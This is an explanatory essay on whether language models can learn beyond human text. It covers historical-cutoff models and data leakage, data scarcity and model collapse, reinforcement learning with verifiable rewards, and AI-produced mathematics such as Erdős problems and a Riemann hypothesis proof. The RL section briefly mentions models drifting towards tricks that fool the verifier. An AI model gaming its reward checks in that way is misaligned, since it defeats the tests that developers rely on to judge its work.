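These are small collections by current standards, and much of the text is in poor condition. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page comes from a scan. Older scanning software garbles unusual layouts and faint print. In experiments by Nick Levine and colleagues, models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from that software's raw output as from careful human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

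#### How later knowledge gets in

Text that is supposed to be old can contain later knowledge, a problem called leakage. Some of this knowledge is inserted when libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to books, or when publishers add introductions and footnotes to new editions. Leakage can also come from wrong dates. The catalogue behind most of TypewriterLM's text sometimes dates a journal by the year it first appeared, so a volume from the 1960s could be mistaken for one published before 1913. Luo and colleagues found that their model knew about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced both to misdated journal volumes.

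Talkie has similar gaps. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed laws he had signed. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Training a base model to answer questions can also introduce modern material, because the usual training examples are modern. Talkie's developers made theirs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing. But they then used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and after that stage an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, rejecting any training answer that contained a word missing from the old passage it was based on, apart from common words such as "the". For a first set of 1,000 examples, however,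 a modern model wrote the questions and people checked them.

To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about historical events from 1700 to 2025. By a lenient count, talkie recalled about nine of the 1,025 events after its cutoff (0.9 per cent), and the leakiest version of TypewriterLM recalled about seven of 1,168. These numbers are low partly because the models recall little of anything. By the same count, talkie recalled 53 per cent of the events before its cutoff, and that version of TypewriterLM only 20 per cent. A model that can't recall most of what was certainly in its training data may also hold leaked facts that a question doesn't bring out. Even one misdated physics textbook could spoil a test of discovery.

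#### What the models can do so far

The date limits affect prediction as intended. These models assign lower probability to descriptions of events after the cutoff than to descriptions of earlier ones. Talkie's loss per character is especially high for the 1950s and 1960s and then levels off.

The clearest attempt to test a model beyond its sources used programming, which didn't exist in talkie's period. Nick Levine and colleagues showed it several short Python programs and asked it to write another, with 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, though the larger old-text models did slightly better than the smaller ones. All their correct answers were either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places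 forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but the model copied the rest of the program from the example.

To measure how much training on old text lowers performance, the same team trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The second model scored higher on average. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well at understanding language and handling numbers. Much of this kind of model's competence therefore doesn't depend on training on web text.

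Old-fashioned wording also affects the scores. In one test, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues rewrote the scenes in nineteenth-century prose, for example changing cookies to biscuits baked at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while that of a modern model with 4 billion weights fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Even so, TypewriterLM answers only 43 per cent of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for talkie and 77 per cent for the modern model.

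Models at this level are nowhere near a fair attempt at general relativity. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, talkie's training took

6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 260 × 10⁹ ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

or about a fifteenth of GPT-3's. Its developers estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The papers on talkie and TypewriterLM raise Hassabis's question, but neither reports an attempt to answer it. If either model tried and failed, this would say more about its size than about prediction.

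TypewriterLM and talkie are also handicapped by having learned from English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he drew on wrote in German. By 1911 he had argued, in German, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and calculated that the Sun should bend starlight. A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with part of general relativity if it learned from a good collection of German texts, but might lack most of what he built on if it learned only from English books.

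The test is also hard to score fairly when the people running it know the answer. A question that mentions curved space gives away the central idea. A physicist who reads a thousand answers and picks out the one that resembles Einstein's has supplied the knowledge of which idea was right. Rewards can also leak the answer if whoever designs them knows the modern theory. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a model given extra training on physics texts from before 1900, as a step toward reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. Its makers used a stricter base model because the standard GPT-1900 had seen some later text, but the rewards could still steer the model toward the modern theory.

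Lesser inventions would make an easier test. Nick Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying. Researchers could write a false but plausible alternative to each real description, then check which one a model trained only on text up to 1930 rates as more probable. This wouldn't require a judge who knows the answer, but people would still have to write the false descriptions carefully, because clumsiness alone would make a description less probable.

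## The limited supply of human text and training on model output

Developers of historical models can only train on text that survives from the period. Current models have far more text available, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web text grows roughly linearly, while the computation used for training grows exponentially. A developer who keeps scaling up will eventually have to reuse old text or have models write more.

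### How much public text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would use up the high-quality text by 2024. In June of that year Villalobos and colleagues moved the date to about 2028. They started from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

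250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in its inputs, the research organisation Epoch AI gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens of web text, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It estimates that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of this text without making their models worse, and that training on the usable part repeatedly has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. Keeping a fifth and counting it three times gives about 306 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of its forecast, puts this effective stock at 300 trillion.

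The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and the trend was growth of 2.4 times a year. Four more years of that gives

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

which is how the forecast arrives at 2028. Its 80 per cent interval runs from 2026 to 2032. The date comes sooner if developers train small models on extra text, as they often do because small models are cheaper to run.

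The projected date moved from 2024 to 2028 mainly because of two findings about training, rather than changes in the web itself. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections of books and papers, which multiplied the estimate of good text by five. They also found that a model can be trained on the same text several times. Another such finding could move the date again.

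TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports Elon Musk's claim that AI training had already exhausted human knowledge. Published figures don't support him, unless he meant only the best text. In April 2025 Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, some of them generated by earlier models. That total was 2.4 times Llama 3's from a year before, which fits the trend, but it was only about an eighth of the effective stock. Since the developers of the largest models seldom publish such figures, outsiders can't tell how close anyone is to the limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concludes that human text might run out by 2030 but that training data won't, because images, video and synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces) can make up the difference.

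Some kinds of text are already scarce. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for 1.3 per cent of web content. If the same share holds for the indexed web, it contains about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese text before filtering, less than half of what Llama 3 was trained on. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk", 2026) describes single orders of up to a million copies.

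Paying people to write wouldn't ease the shortage much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Messaging apps and closed social networks hold perhaps two quadrillion more tokens, but training on them would violate users' privacy and postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half.

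### Repeating, filtering and rewriting

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how much a model gains from reading the same text again. Suppose a model goes through 1 billion tokens four times and ends up with the same loss as an identical model that read 3.1 billion different tokens once. The 3 billion repeated tokens then did the work of 2.1 billion new ones, so each was worth 0.7 of a new token. In general the value is

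η = (U_eq − U) ÷ (D − U)

where U is the amount of unique text, D is the total the model reads, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss.

On a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per weight. At that average, five passes make a text worth 3 times its size (1 + 4 × ½) and ten passes make it worth 5.5 times its size, close to the multiplier in Epoch AI's forecast. But the largest model in this experiment had 361 million weights, about 1/200 as many as the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.

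Too much repetition makes a model begin to overfit, which means that it learns details of its training text that don't help it predict anything else. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that with only 200 million tokens of text, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million weights. Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition depends on the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per weight. This explains why, with the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to four for one with 2 billion. Training on one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next also raised the loss, compared with spreading the repeats out.

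Changing the text slightly on each training pass can delay overfitting. Diffusion language models, which learn to restore hidden words, resist overfitting better than models that predict the next token. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies techniques from diffusion models to next-token models.

Filtering makes a collection of text smaller but better. In one study that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best results came from a tenth of the raw web text, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Filtering therefore selects the text worth repeating and can't be counted as a further source of text on top of repetition.

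A model can also rewrite existing pages in new words. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a language model paraphrase noisy web pages, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Training on the paraphrases together with the originals was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, compared rewriting with repetition in 2025. A model trained ten times on the same encyclopedia texts answered 23.8 per cent of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites answered 28.9 per cent correctly. New wording seems to make facts easier to learn, but the only facts it can add are those the rewriting model had already learned, and it may also add that model's mistakes.

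### How repeated copying loses variety

Models can also write text from scratch. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The main worry about training on this text is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output.

The effect is easiest to see with a model far simpler than a language model. Suppose a bakery's loaves have an average height of 12 centimetres and a standard deviation of 2, so the variance is 4. Someone measures 100 loaves and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to their heights. They throw the measurements away, have a computer draw 100 heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

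The variance of the fitted curve is the average squared distance of the heights from their own mean. That mean fits the sample better than the true mean does, because it was calculated from the same 100 numbers, so the distances come out slightly too small. With *n* samples,

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

For 100 samples the factor is 0.99, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent of the original. The standard deviation falls from 2 centimetres to about 1.2. If the mean stays at 12 centimetres, the share of loaves taller than 16 centimetres falls from one in 44 to about one in 2,000, although an average loaf still looks right.

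Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias. The expected variance then stays the same, but only because a few runs widen by chance and raise the average. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks to about 36 per cent of its starting value, compared with about 13 per cent without the correction. The mean also moves randomly, by around 1.6 centimetres over 100 rounds.

Rare items can also disappear. If one loaf in 100 is plaited, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A model that has never seen a plaited loaf won't produce one, so the next model, trained on its output, can't recover the type.

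Larger samples slow the process. With a million samples per round, the expected variance would take a million rounds to fall to 37 per cent of its original value, so the bakery example is a poor guide to how fast a large language model would deteriorate. However, even a huge collection contains few examples of most rare things. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that minority languages and dialects have the most to lose, since generated text can easily outnumber the little that their speakers have put online.

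Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models deteriorate when each is trained on the previous one's output. They trained a small model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write text to replace the articles, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later models wrote more and more improbable text. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

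### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Throwing away the measurements is what ruins the bakery's curve. Suppose that the bakery keeps the original 100 heights and every later sample, and fits each new curve to all of them. In round *k* the new sample is only one part in *k* of the collection, and the expected variance shrinks by a fraction of 1/(100k²). Over all rounds that comes to

(1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × (1 − 1/900) × … ≈ 0.984

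On average, the variance never falls below 98 per cent of the original, even though after 100 rounds only one height in 100 belongs to a real loaf.

In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in a more general setting. They proved that in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each synthetic set replaces the last. If the sets accumulate, the error stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times its value in the first round. The loss of small language models trained on children's stories likewise rose when the researchers replaced the data, but not when they added to it.

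Not everyone accepts that this settles the matter. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that 0.1 per cent can be enough to stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because a model that has collapsed by one definition may still be usable by another. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature. Some mean that the error grows without limit, some that rare items disappear, and some that more data no longer helps. *ForTIFAI* (2025) counts the rounds until performance falls below a chosen threshold, while the share of real data drops from 100 to about 15 per cent.

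The 0.1 per cent result is about progress stopping, and a model may be very good by the time it stops. Imagine a model that perfectly learns a collection in which a share ε of the documents is synthetic. The probability it gives to any human document is at least 1 − ε times the correct one, so its extra loss on human text is on average at most

−log₂(1 − ε) bits per document

For ε = 0.1 per cent this is 0.0014 bits over a whole document, and for 35 per cent it is 0.62 bits, still very little for a page of text. The true figure is higher because real models learn imperfectly and have limited capacity, but one generation of training on mixed text does not look dangerous by itself.

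The web is already mixed to about this extent. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) examined 10,000 pages collected in July 2026 and found signs that AI had written or substantially edited one in ten of them, and 35 per cent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew notes that pages with a date aren't a random sample and that AI-detection software makes mistakes. The old pages are also still online, so the real situation is closer to accumulation than to replacement.

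### Why human culture doesn't collapse

People have long learned from the output of earlier people, and their knowledge has mostly grown, whereas models trained on model output can deteriorate. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) looks for the reason in Kirby's work on iterated learning, where an invented language stayed expressive only if the experimenters removed ambiguous words.

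Guo and colleagues had two models with 7 billion weights write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. They compared training on all the passages, a random 70 per cent, and the best 70 per cent. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

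One measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. In text by people this scored 0.43. These are the scores for one of the two models:

| Passages kept | At the start | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.48 |

With no filter, the score first rose to 0.47, so the language became tidier before it degraded. Rare constructions disappeared first. The rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of its variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Some irregular verbs became regular. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" within three generations, but "went" survived.

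Selecting passages therefore helped, unlike shrinking the data at random, but it only slowed some of the losses. Irregular verbs still declined by 15 per cent, compared with 43 per cent without a filter. Every generation also started again from a base model trained on human text, as did the model that judged the passages, so the experiment had two hidden sources of human knowledge.

The physical world tests human culture independently of what anyone writes. A hunter who copies a harpoon badly catches fewer seals, whatever his teachers believed. The bakery example shows how little of this testing may be needed. If each round used 99 generated heights and one fresh measurement of a real loaf, the expected variance would level off at about two-thirds of the original instead of falling towards zero. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that even 1 per cent of real data changes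 the outcome.

Variety among the learners also helps. The Polar Inuit regained their kayaks only because other Inuit had kept the skill, but a single line of models has no other group from which to relearn what it loses. Damian Hodel and Jevin West (2025) divided a text collection among several models and trained them all on their joint output for ten rounds. Groups of a few models deteriorated quickly. Larger groups held up better, unless they were so large that each model had too little text of its own to learn from.

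However, selection doesn't guarantee improvement in such groups. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had copies of a model play a game in which one player gives something up and another receives twice as much. The richer half of each generation survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies. Cooperation grew strongly among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but little or not at all among copies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. Selection was the same for all three, so the outcome also depended on the model.

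### Who decides what is good

Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, objects to synthetic data because someone or something has to select it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says he could easily write a program that produces endless data that make a model worse. At present people decide which data are good, and if the engineers at the AI companies all went on holiday, he says, no one would generate any.

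Sutton gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would first have to work out what data such a drone needs, so the method is limited by what they understand. He adds that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world and will be wrong in places.

The interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested that developers could choose between datasets by seeing which one lowers the loss more. That test works, but it only compares datasets that someone has already thought of making, and people choose the text on which they measure the loss. She also pointed to self-driving cars that companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they differed from real roads. He does not object to simulation if the agent learns its own simulator and can correct it from experience. DreamerV3, which found diamonds in Minecraft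 by practising inside its own world model, works roughly this way.

His objection is weaker where a program can check the answer. Once people have written a proof checker, it can check any number of proofs, including proofs of results its programmers never understood. Villalobos and colleagues list mathematics, programming and games as the fields where synthetic data has shown the most promise, and say it is less clear whether the benefit extends to ordinary language, which is harder to check. People still choose the problems and rules in those fields, but they don't have to judge each example.

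For an essay or a diagnosis, the usual substitute is another model's opinion, as in Guo's experiment. This removes people from the daily work but still relies on judgments the model learned from their writing. Javed's drone falls between these cases and a proof. Checking whether it hit a wall is as easy as checking a proof, but it requires a flight, and a simulated flight is only useful if the simulator reproduces echoes accurately.

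## Learning beyond human text from rewards and checkable answers

Developers can use a proof checker to filter synthetic data and also to train the model that writes the proofs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for code, checks the model's answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. Nobody has to write out a solution, so in principle a model could learn something that appears nowhere in human text.

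### How rewards change a model's answers

Many versions of the method penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Without a penalty, the model may stop writing readable text or drift towards tricks that fool the verifier. Suppose that the starting model gives answer *y* the probability π₀(*y*), and that R(*y*) is the reward for that answer. Training then looks for the probabilities π that maximise

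average reward − β × D(π‖π₀)

D is the divergence that appeared in the model's loss, here with natural logarithms, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain. That requires R(*y*) − β log [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] to be the same for every answer, and solving for π gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

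Take a question whose correct answer starts at 1 per cent. It earns a reward of 1, wrong answers earn nothing, and β is 0.2. The exponential is then e⁵ ≈ 148, so the new probability is

0.01 × 148 ÷ (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) ≈ 60%

Other starting points give very different results:

| Probability at the start | After ideal training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | 0 |

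A reward of any size cannot make an answer more likely if the answer's probability starts at zero. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is out of reach in practice, because the model would need about ten billion attempts to produce it once.

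### Long answers from short steps

Training can get around this limit if a long answer consists of steps that also occur in easier problems. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the proof. Its chance of success is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. But it solves a problem that needs only one of those steps once in ten attempts. By the same formula, ideal training on such one-step problems raises the success rate for each step from 10 to 94 per cent. The model's chance of completing the ten-step proof is then 0.94¹⁰, which is more than half, even though it was never rewarded for a ten-step proof.

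*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the term "multiplicative barrier" for the exponential drop in success as problems get longer. It argues that models overcome this barrier by getting better at problems they can already solve.

Developers can also repeat the process, starting from the improved model. The answer that rose from 1 to 60 per cent in the first round would rise above 99 per cent in a second round with the same β. More importantly, the improved model occasionally solves problems that were hopeless in the first round, so those problems become useful for training.

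The calculation assumes that the long proof needs the same steps as the easy problems, and that the model can tell when to use each one. If a proof depends on an idea that doesn't help with any easier problem, practicing on easier problems won't make the model more likely to find the proof.

### The dispute over pass@k

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives real models new abilities in this way. Much of their argument relies on pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

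Imagine a base model that solves each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves 60 of them 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 never:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model almost ten times better when it gets one attempt at each problem, but with 100 attempts the base model solves nearly every problem while the trained model solves only 60 per cent.

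In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in real models. The RL-trained models did better at small *k*, but their base models matched or beat them at large *k*. Yue's team concluded that RL had made the models more likely to use reasoning they already had, without adding any new ability.

A large *k* can overstate a base model's reasoning ability, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Yue's team read some of the base models' correct answers to hard questions and usually found valid reasoning in at least one. Programming tasks, where a lucky guess is much less likely, showed a similar pattern.

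The best-known reply is ProRL, from researchers at Nvidia, who ran RL for much longer than usual and periodically reset the starting point of the penalty to a recent version of the model. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL expanded what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* also gives a clearer example from its own experiments. A model with 4 billion weights failed all 100 programming puzzles in a set, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after RL in stages, with credit for partial success at first.

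The 12,800 failures are compatible with an average success rate of about one in 4,000, so they don't prove that the base model lacked the ability. But a user who needed thousands of attempts would hardly say the model could solve the puzzles.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of tasks. In its controlled experiments, RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the model's "edge of competence", neither too easy nor too hard. The sceptical studies mostly used standard mathematics and coding problems, which pretraining covers well.

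Later work finds gains and losses in the same model. During RL, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, but over time the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of problems it could solve before. Part of the apparent gain could be luck, because a problem that the base model solves on average once in 256 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of producing 256 failures. A second result is harder to attribute to luck. When the researchers restricted the updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

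The ideal formula does not predict these losses. If two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 per cent, the formula keeps their ratio at nine to one. But real training uses small samples, so it reinforces whichever correct answers happen to be sampled, and the rarer approach can disappear. That approach may have been the only one that worked on some harder problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a training method that protects rare successes, and finds that most of its advantage comes from preserving the ability to solve problems the base model could sometimes solve.

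*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, whose measured contribution to reasoning started near zero and rose steadily during RL. The paper interprets them as behaviours that RL built from scratch, but they may already have been contributing before RL by an amount too small to measure.

Yue's conclusion therefore looks too strong as a general rule, though it describes much ordinary RL fairly well. On familiar subjects, RL mainly makes a model more reliable. It can also help a model solve new problems when the practice problems are just hard enough, and the new solutions probably combine steps the base model could already take.

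### Systems that set their own problems

Developers need a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty, and people can't write enough of them. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system from Andrew Zhao and colleagues, the model invents its own programming exercises. One kind gives a short program and its output and asks for an input that would produce it. A computer runs the program to check the answer. The model also earns a reward for the exercises it sets:

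reward = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

In Absolute Zero, the model receives no reward for an exercise if every attempt at it succeeds or every attempt fails. It gains most from exercises it solves only occasionally. Despite the name, the method starts from a pretrained model, so only the exercises and solutions are free of human examples.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean, with many versions of each. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving the resulting statement. For a hard competition problem, it generated variations, trained on the ones it could solve, and worked towards the original. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*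 (2025) reports that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a pretrained language model and search.

A search can also find new results without changing any weights. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the model's input for the next proposals. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 (7 × 7) required by applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The model's proposals drew on human code and mathematics, but the test provided information that no text contained about which proposals worked.

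### Open problems with a fixed budget

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a model can go beyond its training text, because nobody has written down the answers. But researchers must check that a problem is really open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main online list of Erdős problems, hadn't known about.

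Bloom later helped build a stricter test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that he chose for their difficulty and interest from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model has one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with $300 of computation, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. None of the models in the first evaluation could have seen a solution in training, since no solution was known.

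GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
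| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two problems on every attempt and three on only some attempts, while 172 attempts on most of the other problems produced no solutions. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful attempts were cheap, and nearly all the money went to failed ones.

The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because the model also has to write its proof in Lean. When an earlier OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The short proof could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked, so the Lean version had to derive it.

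By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most results followed one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but some of the most striking did not. One of these concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

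OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate. It also withheld the problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish them. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problems the model can't solve.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more.

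Lean proofs cover about 42 per cent of the main results, a figure Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave at the end of November. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Other mathematicians found some of the writing too poor to follow.

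A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem and that the result is new. The Lean proof can also differ from the paper that goes with it. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code didn't correspond to the written argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

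Novelty is also a matter of degree. OpenAI had announced ten results from Astra in August, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them. That weakens OpenAI's account of how much was new, but human mathematicians also build on recent papers, and the proofs themselves were not in the literature.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest example of a major result that no earlier text contained is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the important zeros of the zeta function lie. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean.

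A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. An error could now go undetected only if all of these programs failed at once.

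Alpöge's role makes it harder to say what the model can do by itself. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", after months of joint work that produced over 250,000 pages. He also says he steered the research towards a promising approach. We also don't know how much RL contributed, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparison that separates its effect from pretraining's.

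Even so, the result rules out a strict version of the imitation ceiling, because a system that began by predicting human text has helped produce a verified proof that people had sought for more than 160 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

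### Research without a verifier

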